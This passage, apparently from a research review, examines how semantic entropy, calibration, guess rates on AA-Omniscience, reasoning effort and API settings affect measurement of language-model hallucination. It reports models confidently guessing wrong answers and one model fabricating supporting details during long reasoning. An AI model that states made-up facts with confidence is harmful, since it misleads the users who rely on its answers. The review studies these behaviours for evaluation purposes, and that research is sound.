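RENT works when a model's most confident responses are also more likely to be right. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated most strongly with confidence in the last few tokens, which contain the final answer. If the model were most confident in a wrong answer, as when B is correct in the sharpening example, training would reinforce the error. The researchers acknowledge that RENT does not help with problems beyond a model's ability.

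A related training method rewards each response that matches the model's most common answer. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a study in which the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. Yet this kind of training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

The review's explanation is that wrong answers rarely match a wrong majority. If a model's most common answer is wrong but makes up only two of ten samples, the method mistakenly rewards those two and correctly rejects any other wrong answers. At the start of one training run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This protection weakens as a model's wrong answers converge, because more of them match the majority and earn a reward.

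*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) gives another reason why such training can succeed. All questions share the same parameters, so at practical batch sizes a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Mistaken rewards on different questions largely cancel out unless they push the parameters in the same direction. In five models, mistaken rewards did this no more than random rewards did. The sharpening example treats a question in isolation, so it overstates the effect of one mistaken reward. Training with true answers still gave better final results.

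Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they do not cancel out. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that a model trained with an automatic checker that makes systematic errors can learn consistent unwanted behaviour, and that the pattern of the errors matters more than their overall rate. A checker that always accepts the same false claim could therefore do more harm than one that makes more mistakes at random.

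### Consistent errors before and after training

For models that have only been pretrained (base models), agreement between sampled answers is often a good guide to accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. When a base model answered without reasoning first and 70% of its answers to a question had the same meaning, that answer was right about 70% of the time.

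They explain this through the pretraining penalty. Suppose a model gives its most likely answers 70% probability on a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering that probability would reduce the model's average penalty, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. But this adjustment requires the model to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. A model that reasons first usually can't do that, because its answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

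Reinforcement learning doesn't use the same penalty, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that both instruction tuning with it and reasoning before answering made the models less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, regardless of chat format.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, defined as errors where the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 95%. The base models made 345 confident errors in total, and the instruction-tuned models made 6,351.

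The researchers then sampled ten more answers to each question with a confident error. In the instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of these errors recurred as the same false name or fact. That is roughly 4,300 repeated errors, compared with at most 345 confident errors in the base models. The AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting errors fell from a useful 0.78 to 0.51, which is little better than chance.

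Accuracy also fell in all five models, by 8 to 11 percentage points, so they made more errors overall rather than only making the same errors more consistently. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper reports a 35-fold increase in confident errors for Qwen3 8B in one comparison and a tenfold increase in another. The base and instruction-tuned versions received different prompts, but when given the base models' plain prompts, the instruction-tuned versions still made at least four times as many confident errors.

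Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by training the same model with different rewards. They used 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and also tested the model on datasets it had not trained on. They measured confidence with semantic entropy. The table gives the results for their Llama model.

| Dataset and measure | Before training | Reward for correctness | Reward for correctness and agreement |
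|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 18.8% | 30.8% | 27.0% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.295 | 0.257 | 0.098 |
| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.705 | 0.809 | 0.913 |
| NQ-Open, accuracy | 44.9% | 45.1% | 44.6% |
| NQ-Open, calibration error | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.110 |
| NQ-Open, AUROC | 0.736 | 0.696 | 0.767 |

Rewarding correct answers improved accuracy, calibration and error detection on the dataset used for training. On NQ-Open, accuracy hardly changed, while calibration and error detection got worse. The model's answers there probably agreed more often, even though they were about as accurate as before. Average calibration hardly changed for the Qwen and Mistral models in the same study, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse.

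The last column adds a reward for useful disagreement. A correct answer gets more of it when the other samples agree, and a wrong answer gets more when they disagree. For example, with eight samples, a wrong answer that five of the other seven repeat gets 2/7 of this extra reward, while one that no other sample repeats gets all of it. The extra reward somewhat lowers accuracy on HotpotQA but makes errors easier to detect, so high semantic entropy is more useful than low on questions that a model can't answer correctly.

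The best comparison for reasoning is in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The table shows four of these comparisons, all for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its final column is the product of the other two.

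| Benchmark | Questions with at least two wrong samples, off and on | Chance that two wrong answers match, off and on | Rough total of matching errors, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 103, 26 | 30%, 49% | 31, 13 |
| AIME | 77, 28 | 10%, 19% | 7, 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 120, 83 | 61%, 74% | 73, 62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75, 48 | 59%, 77% | 44, 37 |

Reasoning made errors much rarer, but the remaining errors were more consistent. The rough total of consistent errors fell in all nine comparisons for which the paper gives the number of questions. The total is inexact because it weights a question with two wrong samples the same as one with eight. Still, the drop suggests that reasoning did not increase the number of consistent errors, unlike the training in the opening example.

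However, agreement became a slightly worse predictor of which answers were right. Outside the dataset Althoubi used to develop the tests, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. The comparison tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of reasoning training.

### When every sample is wrong

Semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of these unanimous sets of answers were wrong in some datasets. Its published figures imply that about 44% were wrong for Qwen3 8B on a set of Chinese factual questions, and about 14% for ERNIE-21B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Baidu, on TriviaQA.

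Semantic energy, an alternative to semantic entropy, uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between scores but discards their overall level, which may be higher for subjects that the model saw often in training. Semantic energy averages the negative logits of the tokens in a cluster, so two sets of unanimous answers can have different values. On unanimous sets, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. The improvement is modest, and the method requires logits, which many commercial models don't provide.

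A model's samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Althoubi describes a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain answer positions. Ding did not record the exact model versions, which makes the 48% figure less certain.

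Tan and colleagues tested error detection separately for consistent and variable errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for variable errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. The low scores for consistent errors follow almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors that did not vary, while some correct answers varied.

Comparing answers with a second model's can reveal some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. If most consistent errors came from misconceptions in widely shared training text, the two models would probably share more of them. Some may instead be guesses that became fixed during training, with different guesses in each model. However, the Llama model is five times larger, so the overlap may be low because it answered more of the questions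 correctly.

The common misconceptions in TruthfulQA are the hardest case for semantic entropy. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2 7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. A model that has learned a popular falsehood may repeat it in every sample, and learning more from the same training data could make the error more consistent.

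Cho and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and these reached 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA. The models' internal states may therefore contain information about an answer's truth that their output doesn't reveal. But the classifiers learned from the dataset's labelled right and wrong answers, and semantic entropy needs no such labels. The researchers also supplied the answers instead of having the models write them. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged little better than chance on three other datasets.

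### What a fall in entropy implies

Without accuracy figures, a fall in semantic entropy shows only that a model's answers agree in meaning more often. The model may have learned more, but sharpening or a lower temperature would have the same effect. For base models that answer directly, Nakkiran and colleagues' results make it reasonable to expect fewer errors. That inference is much weaker for the instruction-tuned and reasoning models that most people use.

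If accuracy rises on the same questions and the model always gives an answer, it is making fewer false statements, whatever happens to entropy. Reporting accuracy and entropy together can also reveal some of the consistent errors. With five samples, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.50 nats, which occurs when four answers agree and one differs. Dividing average entropy by 0.50 gives the largest possible share of questions on which the answers vary.

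In the opening example, average entropy after training is 0.08 nats, so the answers vary on at most about 16% of questions. Because the model gets 25% wrong, it must repeat the same wrong answer on at least 9%. The true figure is 20%, which can't be calculated from the two averages alone. Before training, the same calculation allows variation on up to 64% of questions, more than the 30% the model gets wrong, so the errors could all be on questions where its answers vary. To find out whether training removed confabulations or turned them into consistent errors, researchers need to count variable and consistent errors separately, which they can do by grading the samples already used to calculate entropy.

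## Whether differences come from willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can make fewer false statements by declining more questions, even if it has learned nothing new. Some of the differences between large and small models, or between reasoning models and ordinary ones, may therefore come from how readily they say "I don't know", which depends partly on what their developers rewarded in training.

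### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model scores best on most tests by always guessing, however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Their solution is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

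p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should abstain. The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which seems to be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 67% sure.

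Some human exams also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering. Without one, a model can't adjust its caution to each test, and no single level is best for all of them.

They also argue that hallucination is avoidable. A tiny program that did no reasoning would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know". But it would be useless for most questions, because abstaining only removes wrong answers.

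On some questions, reasoning reduces errors by finding the right answer, so willingness to abstain can't explain all the differences between models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to answer only if it knew, and its answer was 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and reliably counts one D.

### Measuring guesses with AA-Omniscience

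A test can show how much abstention matters only if it counts wrong answers and refusals separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number.

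Models answer without web search or other tools. They are prompted to answer only if they are confident and to treat abstaining as better than being wrong. Another model grades each response. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

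The test reports three main figures:

- accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly;
- an index from −100 to 100, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones;
- the guess rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, with partially correct answers counted like abstentions.

The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The prompt doesn't state that threshold, so what counts as "confident" is left to each model. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

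The guess rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so multiplying it by the share of such questions gives the overall error rate:

Overall error rate = guess rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model can therefore have a higher guess rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard has an example from early 2026, when both of these models were tested on the original version of the test.

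| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GLM-5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 27% |
| Guess rate | 50% | 34% |
| Overall error rate | 0.50 × 0.45 = 22% | 0.34 × 0.73 = 25% |

Gemini guessed on half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while GLM-5 guessed on a third. But GLM-5 gave more wrong answers overall because there were far more questions it couldn't answer. A user who wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs the overall error rate, because the guess rate covers only questions the model can't answer.

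Neither figure shows whether the wrong answers are confabulations, because models answer each question only once in the test. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for some models and found that the overall index barely changed, but individual answers could still have changed between runs.

### Guess rates in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). The table shows three models' results on this version, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and all the overall error rates are calculated from each model's index and guess rate. The last column applies the three-point penalty from the earlier example to the same answers.

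| Model and effort setting | Guess rate | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Index (penalty of 1) | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly but was wrong more than three times as often as Carbon and about eight times as often as Argon. For every 100 questions, it got about 7 more right than Carbon and 13 more wrong. It would rank first on a test that counted only right answers, second if each wrong answer lost one point, and last if each lost three. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus, since it might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated a larger penalty.

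OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% at max effort on version 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, also at max effort. But only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have got more than 65% of the questions right. Its overall error rate was therefore at most about 21%.

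Among the three models in the table, the share of questions not answered correctly ranges from 35% to 52%, while the guess rate ranges from 4% to 50%, so most of the difference in their error rates comes from how often they guess. If Opus had guessed at Carbon's rate without losing any right answers, its error rate would have been about 4%, slightly below Carbon's. The companies don't disclose the models' sizes, so these figures can't be used to test whether size affects the guess rate.

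Guess rates from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Argon's guess rate was 15% on the original version and 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's was 51% and 50% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions, added others and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. These changes could matter most for a cautious model. If Argon answers only when it has good evidence, a larger share of its apparent errors may have come from questions with faulty reference answers.

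### What a lower guess rate means

A model can lower its guess rate by becoming more cautious and withholding some right answers along with wrong ones. It can also lower it by getting better at recognizing which of its answers are wrong and withholding only those. Comparing accuracy and the error rate across successive models helps distinguish these two explanations. The table compares them for three Google models on the original version of the test.

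| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50% | 15% | 8% |

Wrong answers fell by 18 percentage points between the first two models, while right answers fell by less than one. Greater caution alone would probably have reduced right answers more, so Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have become better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Argon's wrong answers fell by a further 15 points, but its accuracy also fell by about 5, which looks more like extra caution. Both changes reduced false answers without increasing the models' knowledge.

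OpenAI made a similar change. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points to 63%. The overall error rate therefore fell from roughly 38% to 19%. About four-fifths of that net drop came from a rise of about 15 points in abstentions or partial answers, and the rest came from more right answers.

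These comparisons support Kalai and colleagues' view that developers can change how readily models guess. They don't show which part of training caused the change, because the companies altered many other things between releases.

### Guess rates and model size

Open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, give better evidence about size. The early-2026 leaderboard includes the Qwen3.5 family. The table lists total parameter counts and uses the version with reasoning where the leaderboard has two versions of a model.

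| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1% | 37% | 36% |
| 4B | 13% | 80% | 70% |
| 9B | 15% | 82% | 70% |
| 27B | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| 122B | 25% | 85% | 64% |
| 397B | 31% | 89% | 61% |

The smallest model had almost no relevant knowledge but gave the fewest wrong answers, because it gave no clear answer to most of the questions. It may have held back when it was likely to be wrong, or it may often have failed to produce an answer at all.

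From 4 billion parameters upward, larger models answered more questions correctly but also guessed more often when they lacked the answer. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points between the 4B and 397B models, while the error rate fell by only 8 or 9. If the 397B model had kept the 4B model's guess rate, its error rate would have been about 55% instead of 61%, so more frequent guessing cancelled about two-fifths of the possible reduction in errors.

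Differences between developers were much larger than differences within this family. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's cheapest tier, answered 17% of the questions correctly with reasoning, which put it between the 9B and 27B Qwen models. But it guessed on only 26% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so its overall error rate was 22%, about a third of the rate for those two models. Haiku would have been a better choice than a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters for a user who mainly wants to avoid false answers.

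Larger Qwen models give fewer false answers, apart from the very smallest, but size is a poor predictor of false answers across model families. Someone comparing a small Claude model with a large Qwen model could easily conclude that scale increases hallucination, when the difference mainly reflects how the two developers handle uncertainty.

### Reasoning switched on and off

The leaderboard also lists several models with reasoning on and off, as well as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model. Each cell in the table gives the figure without reasoning, then with it. The last row compares V3 with R1.

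| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 29%, 38% | 90%, 51% | 64%, 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41%, 46% | 75%, 60% | 45%, 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23%, 34% | 48%, 65% | 37%, 42% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21%, 27% | 66%, 95% | 52%, 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 25%, 31% | 89%, 90% | 67%, 62% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in every row, by 5 to 11 percentage points, but its effect on wrong answers ranged from a fall of 32 points for GPT-5.1 to a rise of 17 for GLM-4.6. The effects differ because reasoning changed the models' guess rates in opposite directions. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 declined to answer many more questions, while GLM-4.6 almost stopped declining. This could explain why some researchers find that reasoning reduces hallucination and others find that it increases it, even when all of them measure correctly.

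Only the last row tests reasoning training, since the others compare two modes of one model. R1's guess rate was almost the same as V3's, and R1 gave fewer wrong answers because it got more questions right. Reasoning training didn't make DeepSeek's model noticeably less willing to abstain, but V3 already gave a definite answer to 92% of the questions, so its abstention rate had little room to fall.

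OpenAI's o1 gave no answer, or only a partial one, to 20% of the questions, and its successor o3 did so for 8%. Compared with o1, o3 got more questions right (38% against 35%) but also more wrong (54% against 45%). The two models' results on PersonQA show the same pattern, and a change in how OpenAI rewarded guesses could explain both sets of results.

### More reasoning from the same model

On the leaderboard, longer reasoning has no consistent effect for three OpenAI models tested at different effort settings. The "neither" column combines abstentions with partially correct answers.

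| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-5, low | 37% | 47% | 15% |
| GPT-5, medium | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5, high | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 22% | 72% | 7% |

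Moderate reasoning helped both GPT-5 models avoid wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 39 percentage points between minimal and medium effort, but its right answers rose by only 4, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. At high effort, it answered some of the questions it had declined at medium effort, which raised its right answers by about 2 points and its wrong answers by 8.

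In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) studied this in more detail. They gave 14 reasoning models factual questions from three benchmarks, including SimpleQA, without web search. They made the models reason for longer by raising the effort setting or thinking budget, or by adding the word "Wait", as Podolak and Verma did. They recorded right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

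More reasoning hardly improved accuracy for most models. At its highest setting, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens and was no more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 models did improve, by over 6 percentage points on SimpleQA, but mainly because the smallest budgets cut off their reasoning.

Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the overall error rate rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

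Zhao and colleagues then looked at the questions where a model gave a false answer at one setting but not at the other. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the false answers that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning longer became abstentions, and the other 6.9% became correct answers. For the distilled model, 88.8% became abstentions. With gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new false answers at the higher setting were to questions it had declined at the lower one. The change in false answers therefore came almost entirely from whether the model answered, rather than whether it knew the answer.

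Some of these changes would probably have happened without extra reasoning. The comparison used one response per question from each setting, and a model that sometimes declines a question and sometimes guesses can switch between the two by chance. Sampling each question several times at both settings would show how much of the switching was random. But chance alone is unlikely to explain an overall rise of 25 points.

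gpt-oss-20b's reasoning suggests why it began to answer more often. On a question about when a researcher received an honour, at low effort it went through a few possibilities and then abstained. At high effort, it started with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details and ended up fairly confident in 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief.

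They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens at high effort than at low effort. The model didn't settle on its wrong answers sooner at high effort, but it wrote much more after first mentioning them.

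Zhao and colleagues argue that longer reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never stored. Gekhman and Calderon's teams found that switching reasoning on improved recall, which is compatible with this argument because the gains probably came mostly from stored facts. Zhao and colleagues agree that some reasoning can be better than none. Their results are about lengthening the reasoning of models that already reason.

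A one-sentence instruction in the prompt can also change how often a model answers by more than most differences in size or reasoning effort do. When the researchers told the models to answer only if they were sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions, so the researchers removed that instruction for those two models.

### Refusals and semantic entropy

Ten refusals form one cluster and have a semantic entropy of zero, just as ten identical answers do. If some samples decline and others guess, the entropy can be high:

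Semantic entropy = D + a × G

D is the entropy of the choice between answering and declining, a is the share of samples that give an answer, and G is the semantic entropy of those answers alone. If five samples decline and five give different answers, D is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and G is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. The total is D + aG = 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.609 = 1.50 nats.

| Ten samples for one question | False answers | Semantic entropy |
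|---|---|---|
| Ten identical wrong answers | 10 | 0 |
| Five refusals and five identical wrong answers | 5 | 0.69 nats |
| Ten different wrong answers | 10 | 2.30 nats |
| Five refusals and five different wrong answers | 5 | 1.50 nats |
| Ten refusals | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline half the time on questions it can't answer. This halves false answers in both of the cases above, but semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 nats where the model had repeated one error and falls from 2.30 to 1.50 nats where its errors were scattered. Average entropy could go up or down as the model becomes more cautious, depending on which kind of error was more common. The average would fall to zero on these questions only if the model always declined them.

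Clustering can distort the result further. "I don't know" and "I can't confirm this without a source" both decline to answer, but an entailment model may not classify them as implying each other. They would then go in separate clusters, and a model that always declined would appear uncertain. Putting every refusal in one cluster avoids this.

A fairer comparison of two models would report how often each declines and calculate entropy only for the answers it gives. Even then, the models would be answering different sets of questions. A cautious model may decline mainly where its guesses would have varied, since samples often disagree when confidence is low. Its remaining errors would then be mostly the same across samples. Gemini 4 Argon could have a very low rate of confabulation and still repeat most of its few errors every time, which asking each question once wouldn't reveal.

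## Comparing models from different providers

A ranking of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon by average semantic entropy may reflect sampling settings, the default amount of reasoning or the length of the answers as well as the models themselves. Each provider sets many of the conditions under which its models answer, and these conditions differ even when researchers ask every model the same questions and sample several answers to each.

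### Price as a substitute for size

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their commercial models, so researchers sometimes use price as a rough guide to size. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models that had no reasoning training. The models had to work out who won a penalty shoot-out under altered rules. When every miss earned a point, models costing $0.50 to $1.00 per million input tokens averaged 85% accuracy, while those costing $0.10 to $0.20 averaged 96%.

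Price was a poor guide to model size here, and using it made larger models appear to do worse. The expensive group included Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, which scored 48%, while the cheap group included Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, which scored 96%. The expensive group's two models with 405 billion parameters both scored 99%.

Most comparisons between price tiers probably overstate the effect of scale, because a provider's flagship is often newer than its cheaper models and benefits from other improvements too.

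### Temperature

Researchers usually reach commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send questions along with settings such as temperature. They can no longer choose the temperature for most current reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has a similar instruction, and the API returns an error for some temperature values.

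Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommended keeping the temperature at 1.0, because lower values could make the model repeat itself or do worse at mathematics. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the API now ignores any other value for that model.

An ignored setting is worse for research than an error, because the experiment still runs and the researcher may not notice. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. If a study sets a temperature of 0.3 for every model, older and open-weight models will run at 0.3, but some reasoning models will run at their defaults and look less consistent than they would at 0.3.

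Temperature can also reverse a ranking when both models use the same setting. Suppose each answer is a single token. Model A gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, while model B gives one answer 70% and six others 5% each. At temperature 0.5, the software squares B's probabilities, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and each 0.05 becomes 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.505, gives B's top answer a probability of 97%.

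| Temperature | A's top answer | A's entropy | B's top answer | B's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.67 nats | 70% | 1.15 nats |
| 0.7 | 64% | 0.65 nats | 88% | 0.59 nats |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.62 nats | 97% | 0.19 nats |

Model A looks more consistent than model B at temperature 1 but less consistent at 0.7 and 0.5. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates B's rare answers but has little effect on A, whose two answers are almost equally likely.

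The effect of temperature is harder to predict in longer answers because temperature applies to every token, including those in the chain of thought. The safest choice is to sample every model at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Researchers can then repeat the test at a lower temperature on the models that allow it, to see whether their ranking holds.

### Missing token probabilities

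OpenAI also instructs developers not to request log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to its tokens) when reasoning is on. Researchers then have to use discrete semantic entropy, which causes little bias because it usually agrees with the weighted version. If a study used the weighted version for one provider and the discrete version for another, the second provider's model might look slightly more variable whenever a very rare answer appeared.

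A larger problem is that researchers may leave out models that don't supply probabilities. Albright and colleagues limited their entropy analysis to models from OpenAI and Google for this reason. They listed six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, three Gemini Flash models, and GPT-4o mini twice, under its general name and a dated one, which may well be the same model. Wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones.

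The entropy analysis did not include any of the expensive models or the two models classed as reasoning models, which had both answered every question correctly without worked examples. Yet the paper's conclusion attributes the expensive models' poor results to lower confidence and cites the entropy analysis as support. That explanation could be right, but the experiment can't confirm it. The analysis also measured token entropy, so its figures don't show how often repeated answers would agree.

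### Effort settings and hidden reasoning

Providers offer reasoning budgets as effort levels with similar names, but "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for two models. The default levels also differ. The table combines information from OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

| Model | Effort levels | Default | Can users switch reasoning off? |
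|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low to max, five levels | medium | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none to max, six levels | medium | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | five levels | high | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | no |

A study that left every model at its default reasoning effort would run Fable 5.2 at "high" and the other three at "medium". This would probably favour Fable on problems a model can work out, since extra reasoning made many models steadier in *Humanity's First Exam*. On questions about obscure facts, the extra reasoning could help or hurt Fable. Even a comparison within one company can be skewed, because Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium" and Fable 5.2 to "high".

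Researchers can compare two models at a similar amount of reasoning by testing each at several reasoning settings, recording how many reasoning tokens it used, and plotting entropy against that number. This is better than setting every model to "high", which can mean different amounts of reasoning for different models. Even at similar token counts, one company's model may accomplish more per token than another's.

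Intermediate services can also change the effort setting. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used it to compare low and high effort would have run the same condition twice and might have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference.

According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026), users pay for the chain of thought but don't see it, so researchers can't check whether matching answers came from compatible reasoning. Methods such as RACE, which compare the chains, won't work on models that hide their reasoning.

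Fable 5.2's hidden reasoning counts towards its response length limit, so a low limit can cut the model off before it writes any visible text. Discarding these blank responses can make the model look more consistent, because it may remove the questions that need the most reasoning, while treating each blank as a different answer makes the model look less consistent. Researchers should set a generous limit and count unfinished responses separately.

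### Routing and updates

The model name in a request doesn't always identify which model answers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models in that family. OpenAI could later assign the same name to a different model.

Safety systems can also pass a request to another model. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* reports that when Anthropic's system flagged a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. With Fable 5.2, developers can choose whether another model retries a declined request. A test made up of life-science questions could trigger such systems much more often.

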